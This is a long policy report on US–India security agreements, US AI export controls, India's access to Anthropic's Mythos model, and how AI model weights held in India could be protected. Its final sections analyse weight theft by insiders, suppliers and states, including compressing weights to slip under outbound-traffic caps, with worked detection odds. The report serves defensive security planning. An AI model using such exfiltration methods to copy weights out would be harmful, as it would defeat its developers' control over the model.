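Before the Indian government gives an American secret to a contractor, GSOMIA requires it to check the company's ability to protect the information, grant security clearances to the site and to each employee who needs access, and explain to those employees their legal duties. It must then inspect the site periodically. Indian law and licensing rules set the detailed requirements.

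India's Department of Defence Production revised those rules in June 2025, in its *Security Manual for Licensed Defence Industries*. The manual applies to state-owned defense companies and private companies that hold a defense license. Before a company starts production, it must promise to comply and put the security measures in place. Agencies of the home and defense ministries can inspect it. Any area of a private plant that handles classified material becomes a "prohibited place" under the Official Secrets Act of 1923, the law under which India prosecutes spying.

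Companies that make more sensitive products must follow stricter rules. Category A covers the most sensitive products, such as radars, warships, complete weapons and software. Category B covers many components, such as wing assemblies and gun barrels. A company that makes both must keep the two kinds of work separate or apply the Category A rules to all of it.

New rules require every licensed defence company to have a chief security officer who is an Indian citizen, according to *Security Manual for Licensed Defence Industries, 2025* by Saikia, Kumar and Kapoor (2025), lawyers at the Indian firm Trilegal. In Category A, this person must be a former officer of the armed forces, paramilitary forces or police. Companies with an annual turnover above 2.5 billion rupees also need a dedicated head of cybersecurity. Government agencies vet both people before they start and again every three years.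 All employees go through verification, and those doing Top Secret work face closer vetting before they join and periodically afterwards.

Official work must now take place on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. Sensitive areas need biometric locks and a second form of authorization. Companies that hold government technology or defense designs must send their computer logs to the defense ministry's cybersecurity center, which can look for intrusions as they happen. Foreign visitors need the ministry's permission to enter areas where companies work on its projects, and companies must report visits even to ordinary areas. Nobody may enter a vital installation on a tourist visa.

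The written requirements are demanding, but they are new, and Saikia and colleagues point out that the government set no clear deadline for companies already in production. The manual replaced one from 2014 that required much less on cybersecurity. No published inspection results show how many companies comply.

The manual's coverage also depends on the defense license, so a company that develops AI software or runs a data center without one would fall outside most of these rules, even if its work were useful to the armed forces. The Official Secrets Act would still apply if the government gave the company classified information, but that law mainly punishes disclosure and does not specify how to secure a server.

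### How the United States checks its equipment

GSOMIA protects information, so equipment falls under a separate system, end-use monitoring. US law requires every American arms sale to restrict how the buyer uses and transfers the item, and American officials have to check that the buyer complies. According to Rosen and Jackson, the 2009 monitoring arrangement with India covers both government sales and equipment that companies export under license. Before then, the two countries negotiated monitoring terms for each purchase, which led to arguments like the one over the prime minister's aircraft.

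Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and India's foreign minister, S. M. Krishna, announced the arrangement in New Delhi in July 2009. Opposition parties objected that American inspectors would roam Indian bases. Indian ministers replied that both sides would agree on the date and place of each check, and that the Americans would get no general access to military sites. The text is not public, so this description relies on the ministers, who had to defend the deal at home.

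The United States has two main programs for these checks. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry covers weapons that the US government sells, and the State Department's Blue Lantern covers those that companies sell under license. For most Golden Sentry items, Pentagon staff at the embassy combine record checks with what they see on other visits. For the most sensitive, such as shoulder-fired missiles, they carry out the same enhanced checks that apply to encryption devices. Blue Lantern staff often check before a license is issued, for instance, whether the company named as the buyer exists and has any use for the goods.

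India ordered Stinger missiles with its Apache helicopters. If Indian officers bring the missiles to an agreed place, an American inspector can match each serial number with the sales record and see whether anyone has opened the launch tube. The inspector can then be fairly sure that India still has the missiles, but would learn much less about who guards the regular storage site at night or whether someone photographed a missile the month before. The 2009 compromise therefore seems good enough for detecting a missing weapon but weaker for detecting a leaked design.

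Published figures don't show how often Americans carry out checks in India. The State Department's Blue Lantern program completes only a few hundred checks a year worldwide, a small fraction of the number of licenses the department issues, and its annual reports group most results by region. Because officials check so little of what companies sell, a low number of known violations in India would be weak evidence that the technology is well protected there, even if Washington published it.

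### Leaks, spying and servers for Russia

The largest known leak of secrets about an Indian weapon appears to have started in France. In August 2016 *The Australian* reported that it had seen 22,400 pages on the Scorpène submarines that the French shipbuilder DCNS had designed for India. The documents described the submarines' sensors, torpedo system and noise levels, which an enemy could use to find them. According to the newspaper, a former French naval officer working for a subcontractor was believed to have copied the material in 2011. It passed through companies in Southeast Asia before reaching Australia.

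India's navy said the leak seemed to have come from overseas, not India. The navy had an obvious interest in saying so, but the newspaper's account, from a source with no reason to protect India, supports the claim. DCNS described the documents as stolen. The case is therefore a poor argument against trusting India. If anything, it shows that a supplier's weak security can harm its customer, and that subcontractors can defeat an agreement that binds only governments and their main contractors.

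In October 2018, Indian police arrested Nishant Agarwal, an engineer at the Nagpur plant of BrahMos Aerospace, an Indian–Russian company that makes supersonic cruise missiles. Prosecutors accused him of leaking secrets to Pakistani intelligence through people who had approached him online under false names. In June 2024, a court in Nagpur sentenced him to life in prison.

But in December 2025 the Bombay High Court overturned the most serious convictions, including those for spying and cyberterrorism, so the 2024 verdict no longer supports the claim that an Indian engineer sold missile secrets. The court upheld his conviction for a lesser offense under the Official Secrets Act, over secret files on his personal computer, for which he had already served a three-year sentence. An air-gapped network of the kind the 2025 manual requires would make it harder to move files from a secure workplace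 to a private machine, though someone can still carry them out on a storage drive.

The case most closely linked to AI involved hardware rather than secrets. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, had shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August that year. The servers were built for advanced AI chips from companies such as Nvidia, and the shipments were worth about $300 million. Washington had banned exports of such hardware to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Later in October the US Treasury sanctioned Shreya and other Indian companies that it accused of supplying Russia.

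India's foreign ministry responded that, as it understood the matter, the companies had not broken Indian law. This is a serious point, because India does not join sanctions imposed by individual countries, so goods that American law forbids a company to resell may be legal to export from India. GSOMIA's custody rules would not have helped, because the servers were commercial products that no government had classified. Advanced hardware could therefore reach Russia even if the Indian state was neither careless nor complicit and simply applied its own law.

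None of the three cases involved an American military secret in official Indian custody. The submarine was French, the missile was a joint project with Russia, and the servers were ordinary commercial goods. No public case shows India losing classified information it received under GSOMIA. India may guard American secrets well, or any losses may have stayed secret, since reports of them under Article 21 go to the other government and not to the public. Washington later decided to sell India MQ-9B drones, which suggests it had seen nothing alarming enough to stop cooperation, but it also had strong strategic and commercial reasons for the sale.

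Three cases over eight years also don't show how often leaks occur, because nobody outside government knows how many Indians have access to foreign secrets or how many breaches go undetected. The United States has had major leaks of its own. The cases do show where custody can fail: at a foreign subcontractor, on an employee's own computer, and in gaps between two countries' export laws.

### India's reasons for distrust

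Some of the best evidence of American spying on India comes from one of those American leaks. In 2013 *The Guardian* published documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency. One showed that the agency had collected 6.3 billion pieces of intelligence from India in a single month, the fifth-highest total of any country. The figure counts records of phone and internet traffic, not messages that analysts read. In 2014 *The Washington Post* reported that an American court had allowed the agency to monitor the Bharatiya Janata Party, among other foreign organizations, in 2010. Modi had just led the party to victory in India's election, and India summoned an American diplomat to complain.

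GSOMIA does not forbid any of this, because it protects only information that one government chooses to give the other. The disclosures make the question the Indian army raised before COMCASA about encrypted messages look reasonable, and help explain why India would rather bring equipment to an American inspector than let the inspector into a base.

American denials of technology left a different kind of distrust. Paul recalls that Washington blocked the sale of Russian cryogenic rocket engine technology to India in the early 1990s. These engines burn extremely cold liquid fuel and can lift heavy satellites. Washington argued that India would use the technology for long-range missiles. India also learned that American objections could affect sales in which no American company took part.

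Sanctions after India's 1998 nuclear tests also interrupted work on its light combat aircraft, a project dating from the early 1980s. The Arms Control Association lists them among several causes of the plane's delays. India later chose an American engine for the aircraft.

Denying India technology can look prudent to the United States, since India cannot leak what it never receives. But it also gives India a reason to keep its own programs and its Russian suppliers. American officials then cite those Russian ties as a reason for caution, so each side's precautions give the other more grounds for distrust.

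### Russian radars near American aircraft

India's Russian S-400 air defense system is the hardest case for both sides. India agreed to buy five units of the system, which combines radars and long-range missiles, for about $5.4 billion in October 2018, a month after it signed COMCASA. Deliveries began in late 2021. The purchase exposed India to possible penalties under a 2017 American law on major arms deals with Russia, but Washington has never imposed them on India.

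The United States did penalize Turkey for buying the same system. It removed the country from the F-35 stealth fighter program in July 2019, just after the first S-400 parts arrived. The White House argued that the F-35 could not coexist with a Russian system that might reveal its capabilities. An S-400 crew that regularly tracked the fighters could record how they appeared on radar at different distances and angles. Russian technicians servicing the system, or hidden functions in its software, might then send the recordings to Moscow.

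The worry is technically reasonable, and GSOMIA could do little about it, because no Indian official would need to hand over a secret document. The S-400 radar would produce new information about an American aircraft by observing it. India could honestly promise not to pass that data on and still be unable to rule out that the equipment was doing so. India could separate its S-400 units from American equipment, restrict Russian access to them, and keep them off shared networks, but Washington would have to take India's word for most of this.

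India's situation differs from Turkey's, however, because Turkey was going to own around a hundred F-35s and operate them near its S-400s for decades. India owns none, although President Trump said in February 2025 that he was opening the way to sell it some. F-35s reportedly joined an exercise in India for the first time in 2026. Visiting jets are much easier to protect than a permanent fleet, because American crews can choose their routes, limit what their sensors transmit, and fit reflectors that disguise the aircraft's true radar signature. India can also agree to keep its S-400 radars away or switched off.

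If the visit went ahead on those terms, it suggests that Washington regards the S-400 as a risk it can manage for a few days. That doesn't mean the US would accept Indian F-35s based beside S-400s. The Indian air force already flies American transports while operating S-400s, but a transport plane's radar signature isn't sensitive in the way an F-35's is.

### The F414 engine: sharing know-how with industry

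Neither inspections nor sealed envelopes can control what engineers learn, and the F414 deal would raise this problem. In June 2023 GE and India's state-owned aircraft maker, Hindustan Aeronautics Limited (HAL), announced a plan to build 99 F414 engines in India for the Tejas Mark II fighter. Paul values the deal at around $1 billion and reports that it would transfer 80 percent of the technology. India's Ministry of External Affairs also calls it a transfer of technology, in a list of agreed projects that includes cooperation on AI.

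At the end of 2025, two and a half years after the plan was announced, the companies had still not signed the F414 production deal. HAL did sign a contract that November for 113 more F404 engines, an older and less powerful GE model that arrives in India complete. Buying finished engines was evidently much easier to arrange than making them together.

Before signing the contract, the companies had to agree on a price, which processes HAL would carry out, and who would pay for a new production line. The US government had already taken the deal through congressional review in 2023, which suggests that Washington's main objections, if it had any, did not cause the delay. Blaming the delay on American fears about Indian security would require better evidence.

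The 80 percent figure also needs careful interpretation. Such percentages usually measure the share of an engine's value that a factory can produce, and a factory can make a turbine blade from instructions without learning how to design a better one. The knowledge most worth protecting includes how to choose alloys, how to cool blades in gas hotter than their melting point, and what failed in years of testing. GE can teach HAL to manufacture the blade while keeping much of this to itself.

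The deal would test the ISA less directly than it might seem. HAL is state-owned, and GSOMIA's Article 20 explicitly covers that type of company. Much engine technology also requires an export license but is not classified. The annex would matter more for the smaller private suppliers that Paul expects to benefit, if GE or HAL had to give them classified data. A process is harder to protect once an engineer who learned it at HAL takes a job elsewhere. American licenses can forbid HAL to pass on GE's drawings, and Indian law can punish the theft of secret files, but inspectors cannot take back what the engineer remembers.

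## What AI technology can the United States share with India today?

American companies can sell India most of their AI technology without US government approval. No US export rule now specifically targets model weights, and the license requirements for advanced chips appear not to apply to sales to India unless the customer is linked to China or another embargoed country. The exception is a small group of models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. India's cybersecurity agency gained access to one of these in November 2026, after months of talks that involved the US government.

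### The rule that controlled model weights

The United States came closest to a general system for sharing AI weights in the last days of the Biden administration. On January 15, 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of civilian technology with military uses, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework required a license to export the most advanced AI chips or the weights of the most capable closed models to any destination. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) calls these the first export controls on model weights.

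The control covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). Models with published weights were exempt.

BIS reasoned that every copy of a model abroad makes theft more likely, even if the holder is trustworthy and the country is an ally with strong export controls. But American developers might need to store models in other countries to serve customers there well. BIS therefore wanted the most advanced weights to leave the United States only under strict security conditions. Officials would judge each license application by the sensitivity of the destination, the performance of the model and the security requirements the recipient had accepted. Pentagon officials consider much the same factors before they release a military secret.

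BIS exempted 18 countries and territories from most of the chip restrictions, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, but not India. India's refusal to join alliances cannot fully explain the decision, because neutral Ireland was exempted. American experts cited in Business Standard's *US restrictions on exports of AI chips likely to hurt India* attributed India's exclusion to its perceived closeness to Russia and to doubts about whether it could control technology as well as the exempt countries. India had by then signed GSOMIA, the ISA and all three later agreements, but these evidently did not settle those doubts, at least for chips.

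India fell into a middle group with Israel and Singapore. According to Business Standard, these countries could import advanced chips equivalent to up to 1,700 Nvidia H100s a year without restrictions. A company that wanted more would need special authorization, with caps rising from 100,000 chips in 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. The big American cloud companies could not place more than 7 percent of their computing capacity in any one country in this group. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at the Fletcher School in the United States, warned that the limit might make Microsoft and Google hesitate to build data centers in India.

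No company ever had to comply with the rule, because on May 13, 2025, two days before its main requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told enforcement officials to ignore it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave as one reason that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". India was one of those countries. The administration promised a replacement, which took another 18 months.

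### What US law controls now

BIS formally withdrew the 2025 rule in mid-November 2026 as part of a new rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect on November 19. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule deletes the export classification for model weights. The law firm describes no replacement. An American company therefore seems to need no license for the weights themselves if it wants to keep a copy of a closed commercial model on a server in Mumbai, and the developer can decide whether to allow this. A model built for a weapon could still fall under the rules on arms exports, and GSOMIA would protect a classified one.

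The United States still controls chip exports, but whether a license is required depends on where the chips go and who will use them. Before November, exporters needed a license to send the most advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight identify these as the countries in the Commerce Department's risk groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. India should be in none of them, because in 2018 the department moved it into a favored group, A:5, with allies such as Germany and Japan. This status may also help Indian chip designers, because the new rule lets designers based in A:5 countries, but not those in Israel, qualify as "authorized", which makes it easier to have their chips manufactured.

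The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but not India, to the countries that need a license. The law firm Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only entities Washington has approved in advance.

Exporters still need a license to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in India, though not to an Indian company. Since November 2023, this requirement has covered any company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operates. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed this in May 2026.

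Until November, a Chinese company could try to avoid this by paying a data center in another country to run its computations on American chips. The new rule requires a license to supply chips to any data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or the other embargoed countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the threshold is less than half the quantity that the 2025 rule let companies export without a license. If that quantity was 1,700 H100s, the new limit is below 850, far fewer than a developer would use to train a leading model.

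Suppose an Indian company that already runs several thousand American chips signs a contract with a Chinese AI developer. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the company would need permission from BIS before starting work, even though the chips arrived legally and never left the building. It would also need permission if it contracted with an intermediary that it knew was training a model for the Chinese developer.

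Most of the enforcement works through suppliers. An American exporter has to ask the Indian data center how it checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data center refuses to answer, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale. American suppliers would then have good reason to stop selling to it. GSOMIA also forbids India to pass on American information without consent, but the Indian government agreed to that restriction. The United States applies the export rules directly to Indian companies, without needing India's agreement.

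It is unclear whether BIS has the power to do all this. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A court could therefore strike down part of the rule. The older advice also suggests that hosted access to an AI model is not normally an export, since the customer receives answers, not the software.

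Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, expects the rule to place little burden on data centers in India. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, he says that operators may only need to collect basic information about their customers, and that India's electricity grid is a bigger obstacle to hosting AI. He also wants Washington to ensure that chips in India are not used to train models for restricted Chinese companies. BIS can add countries to the license list, so India could lose its present position without any say.

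India and Singapore were in the same group in January 2025, but now only Singapore needs licenses, probably because of where chips have leaked. Fedasiuk describes Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia as hubs for computing power that Chinese laboratories rent or that is bound for China, and says that Thailand hosted the servers on which the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model. The best-known Indian case, the servers that Bloomberg reported going from Mumbai to Russia in 2024, involved a much smaller trade, and the buyer was not Chinese. Fedasiuk mentions India's membership of a US-led technology group, but not the defense agreements.

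### Promises without an enforcer

The United States and India have also included AI in a series of political documents since the start of 2025. In these documents, the two countries express an intention to share more technology, but the public accounts contain no detailed rules for protecting it.

President Trump and Prime Minister Modi announced TRUST, short for "Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology", in a joint statement in February 2025. They promised to draw up a roadmap by the end of that year for building American AI infrastructure in India. They accepted that such technology needs protection and controls, but left the details for later.

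In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a program to promote American AI exports. The department invites groups of companies to propose packages of chips, models, applications and security measures for sale abroad. Washington can then help with financing and diplomacy. The packages must comply with US export controls. The program is open to buyers in many countries and gives India no special rights.

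The ten-year defense framework followed in October 2025. When the US embassy in Delhi marked the framework's first anniversary, it named information sharing and science and technology among the priorities, according to The Tribune's *Advancing cooperation across land, sea, air, space, cyberspace* (2026). The embassy's list included no AI system that the two countries had shared that year.

In the trade framework of February 6, 2026, India said it intended to buy over $500 billion of American goods in five years, including technology products, energy, aircraft, precious metals and coal. According to Mondaq (2026), the two governments also agreed to increase technology trade and to cooperate on export controls and reviews of foreign investment. The cooperation on export controls could matter a great deal, because the Russian server shipments exposed a gap between American and Indian law. But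 as of February, the two sides still had to negotiate the interim agreement that the framework outlined. Washington did arrange to monitor one Indian commitment, to stop buying Russian oil. The Commerce Department watches for new purchases and can recommend restoring the tariff that Trump removed in return for that commitment.

India joined Pax Silica two weeks later, on February 20, during an international AI summit in New Delhi. ThePrint's *India joins US-led Pax Silica declaration at AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes Pax Silica as the State Department's main effort on AI and on securing the supply of minerals, chips and equipment that AI depends on. India signed the group's declaration and a separate joint statement with the United States, the "India-US AI Opportunity Partnership" (Joseph, 2026, *India joins Pax Silica Initiative at India AI Impact Summit 2026*).

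| Instrument | Does it bind India? | Who enforces it? | Safeguards for technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST, February 2025 | No; it is a leaders' joint statement | Nobody | A general promise to protect sensitive technology |
| US program to promote AI exports, July 2025 | No; it is an order to US agencies | The Commerce Department, when it selects proposals | Packages include security measures and must obey export controls |
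| Defense framework, October 2025 | Probably not; India describes it as "policy direction" | The two defense ministries oversee it | Stronger protection of classified information is a stated goal |
| Trade framework, February 2026 | Not without a final agreement | The Commerce Department, but only on Russian oil | Cooperation on export controls, without published details |
| Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership, February 2026 | Almost certainly not; they are a declaration and a joint statement | No enforcement body has been announced | Secure supply chains are the general aim |

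GSOMIA is much stricter than any of the newer instruments. Public accounts of those instruments do not describe how an Indian partner must protect a set of model weights.

They may still have some effect, because officials who have promised to cooperate tend to look for ways to approve a sale. But membership of Pax Silica does not guarantee easy access to chips. Singapore was one of the first to sign the declaration, and Washington imposed the new license requirement on it less than a year later.

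### American models on Indian servers

The companies have moved faster than the governments. In October 2025, Google announced that it would spend about $15 billion over five years on an AI data center hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. Two months later, Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for India. The New Delhi summit added a "$200 billion boost" (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Such announcements combine spending over many years, so they are a poor guide to how much computing power India has now.

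A data center in India could run open models, store files for Indian customers, or pass their requests to models in another country, all without holding closed weights. The clearest sign that closed weights are going to India came in August 2026 from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. *Claude AI Gets India Data Residency* (Shinde, 2026) reported that the company would offer Claude from servers in India in the coming weeks, through Amazon's cloud platform Bedrock. Axis Bank, IndusInd Bank and the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the country's main digital payment system, were already using Claude.

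If the service works as Anthropic described, there must be a copy of the model's weights in India, because the computers that calculate its answers need one. When a bank in Mumbai asks Claude to check a loan document, the document, the answer and the copy of the model that handled them all stay in India. The bank has only hosted access, and Amazon operates the machines.

Shinde does not say which Claude models Anthropic would offer this way. They may not include the most capable ones, since companies often introduce models in new regions gradually. But even an older closed model in India would be a significant step, because the 2025 rule would have treated a large enough one as a controlled export.

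Indian customers, including banks and government agencies, asked for local processing so that their sensitive records would stay inside the country. Irina Ghose, Anthropic's India head, said it would let AI into "the systems that matter most". India's wish to keep its data at home therefore gives American companies a reason to move their model weights there. With encrypted radios, the Americans worried most about their property on Indian soil, while the Indian army worried about what would leave the country. A server in India that holds American weights and Indian data has to address both concerns.

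### Who gets Claude Mythos?

India found it much harder to get Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic keeps from general release because it is so good at finding flaws in software. Criminals could use it to break into the same systems that it helps a bank repair. Anthropic first offered it to a few organizations, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, through Project Glasswing, which let them test their own defenses.

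India had good reason to want Mythos. Its companies run software for banks worldwide, and its government has put identity, tax and passport services for 1.4 billion people online. Roy, Bhatia and Sen's *Mythos threat* reported that by May 2026 the technology companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were searching their software for weaknesses that Mythos might expose. They had to use Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic sold openly. The Paypers' *India tests banking systems against Mythos AI threat* reported that NPCI asked for access to Mythos to look for unknown flaws in its payment system, and that Nasscom, the software industry association, also applied.

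Anthropic told Indian officials that the US government would decide whether and when to share Mythos with any country or company, according to officials who spoke to Roy and colleagues. India's foreign ministry therefore took its request for access to Washington. India wanted a secure installation, preferably on its own territory, and had already chosen a building where experts could try the model on sensitive data. Installing Mythos there would have put the weights of one of the most sensitive American models in India, unless the Indians settled for a protected connection to a server abroad.

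A few Indian organizations had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model by early June. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that they would use a preview version through Project Glasswing, but did not name them. It is unclear whether any of them were government agencies.

Days later, the US government reportedly ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to keep foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US Govt Takes Control Over Claud Mythos* (Ghosh, 2026), an article on an Indian business site, reports that Anthropic then suspended access to both. Read literally, such an order would cover an Indian engineer in California as well as an agency in Delhi. The site is a weak source for a decision of this importance, and the article does not make the legal basis clear.

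Later reports do support the broader point that Washington could block access. In July S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, said the government was still discussing Mythos with both Anthropic and the US authorities, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). IANS named American export restrictions on advanced AI as a major hurdle. Meanwhile, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, had set up a "war room" to test software with other models, which reportedly offered 60 to 70 percent of Mythos's capabilities. The article does not explain how this was measured, so the figure is best read as an official's impression that the substitutes were useful but clearly worse.

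In November, IT ministry sources said that CERT-In had access to Mythos and would start using it slowly, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). One of them explained that "the cure should not be worse than the problem". A summary above the article adds that the agency is using limited data in an isolated environment, but the officials quoted in the article do not mention this.

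Neither side has published the terms, so it is unclear where the servers are, who can see what CERT-In types into the model, or whether the US government attached conditions. The most likely arrangement is hosted access, which would let Anthropic record how the agency uses the model and end its access at any time. No official has claimed that India holds the weights.

The Mythos case shows that Washington can have a decisive say over a model without a published rule on weights. It also left India in an awkward position for most of 2026, because an Indian agency that wanted Mythos had no published test to meet and got an answer only after about six months of diplomacy. An Indian company that wants advanced chips, by contrast, can look up the rules to see whether it needs a license.

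## What would it take to protect AI weights, data and research held in India?

Weights, data and research know-how need different kinds of protection. A model's weights are one very large file, so guards, locked rooms and limits on outgoing traffic help prevent theft. These measures do less for data, because a thief can profit from a small part of it, and even less for know-how, which one engineer can explain to another in conversation. No published standard yet describes a facility that could serve Indian customers while protecting the most capable models from a leading intelligence service or the Indian state.

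### Who might steal a model

Most discussions of the problem start from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organization RAND (2024) that drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 ways to attack the weights, from tricking staff into giving up passwords to an armed break-in, and attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere.

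State intelligence services are the most capable attackers. For example, RAND (2024) estimated in the announcement of its study that an amateur might have a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, while the best-resourced state might have a more than 80 percent chance. These figures are rough averages of expert opinion and assume a target with only basic security. Still, a company that can keep out ordinary criminals should not assume it can keep out a state.

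Insiders need less skill than outside attackers because they already have access. The experts agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and the study's list of threats includes bribery, extortion and spies who apply for jobs. Attackers can also get in through suppliers, since a data center depends on other companies for software, chips and even air conditioning. The leak of India's Scorpène submarine documents apparently began with a subcontractor in France.

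The host country's government poses a different threat because it can use the law as well as hackers. RAND mostly assumed that a foreign state would try to steal the weights in secret. It warned that companies would find weights significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on their own soil. Section 69 of India's Information Technology Act lets the government, for reasons that include national security, order whoever is in charge of a computer to help decrypt what is stored on it, and refusal can lead to prison. No public case appears to show India using this power to obtain a model's weights.

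American law creates the same problem for Indian data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators with a warrant can obtain data that a US company controls, even if the company stores it abroad. American courts could therefore reach an Indian bank's records that a US company stores in Mumbai.

### RAND's five levels and current security

RAND sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each.

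| Level | Attackers the system should stop | One measure added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Logins that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights stay on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
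| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights not in production use stay on a network with no outside connection |

The number of independent layers of defense rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed deeply about those above SL3. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

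It is hard to tell how secure the laboratories are today because, according to *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, they do not publicly state which RAND level they meet. Anthropic uses its own scale and announced in May 2025 that it had activated the third level, ASL-3. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes limits on outgoing traffic, which make the weights harder to steal because the files are so large. The accompanying report adds that two people must authorize certain actions. Anthropic says these measures protect the weights against non-state attackers. The company may have gone further since then, but in 2025 it did not claim that its standard would stop Chinese intelligence, for example, or the authorities of a host country.

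Newer standards turn RAND's levels into more detailed requirements. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that a company could put in place within six to twelve months. A European standard described in TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security* sets baseline rules for the whole life of an AI system, so it covers more than theft.

The most ambitious draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes a defense against the equivalent of a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", isolated areas that each occupy a single building and run only approved software. Only people with the highest internal clearance could enter the most sensitive rooms unescorted, and even they would work in pairs. The draft is meant to enable laboratories to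 reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to it, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

The SL5 design would be difficult to use in India. It has no connection to outside networks and mainly serves a laboratory's own research, so it could not answer requests from Indian banks. It also depends on vetting staff as thoroughly as a government would, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can do this alone. An American company would probably need India's government to vet its Indian staff, as GSOMIA already arranges for classified information, even though that government would be one of the possible threats.

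### How long a theft takes

A model's size can slow a thief down if outgoing data is limited. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. A 1-gigabit-per-second line can send that out in about 2.2 hours. If hardware lets only 1 gigabyte leave the building each day, it takes 1,000 days.

Such a cap limits network theft no matter how the attacker got in. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than that over its network.

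But 1,000 days is too optimistic, because a thief can compress the file first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes compressing models so heavily that they needed some further training before they worked properly. A thief might accept that, though a company serving customers would not. On a small model with 1.5 billion weights, compression reached 1.15 bits per weight, and accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell by only 1.6 percent. Results for a model with 70 billion weights suggested that 0.1 bits per weight might be possible, but they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the model performed after further training.

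Their model of a theft also includes the chance of detection. If the defender has a probability *p* of detecting the theft each day, a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>. The table applies this formula to the one-terabyte model, with a cap of 1 gigabyte a day and an assumed 1 percent daily chance of detection.

| What the thief sends | Size | Days needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
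|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 1,000 GB | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 1.15 bits per weight | 144 GB | 144 | 24% |
| 0.1 bits per weight | 12.5 GB | 12.5 | 88% |

These figures assume that the thief can use the entire daily allowance. A real theft would take longer, because customers' answers would use some of the allowance and the thief might have to hide the stolen data inside normal-looking answers. Nobody has published a test of such heavy compression on a trillion-weight model. Even so, compression could cut the time needed to steal the weights under a cap from years to weeks, and the cap would then be useful only if someone were watching the traffic closely.

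A cap also limits how many people can use the model. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. One gigabyte a day would therefore serve around 33,000 people, more than enough for an agency like CERT-In. A payment company with 10 million daily users would need 300 gigabytes a day, and at that rate a thief could extract the whole uncompressed model in just over three days. This may help explain why the experts RAND interviewed argued so heatedly about output limits, which some called incredibly useful and others ineffective and harmful to customers. Text compresses well, so the operator could compress its answers and set a somewhat lower cap.

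Limits on network traffic cannot stop someone from walking out with a storage drive. A pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte, so the security of a facility in India would depend as much on guards and staff searches as on software.

### Why nobody can recall a stolen model

A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice for months. By then the thief may have passed copies to others, and each copy works without the owner's network or encryption keys. Changing the keys therefore can't disable a stolen model the way it shuts out a stolen radio, which is useful only for talking to others.

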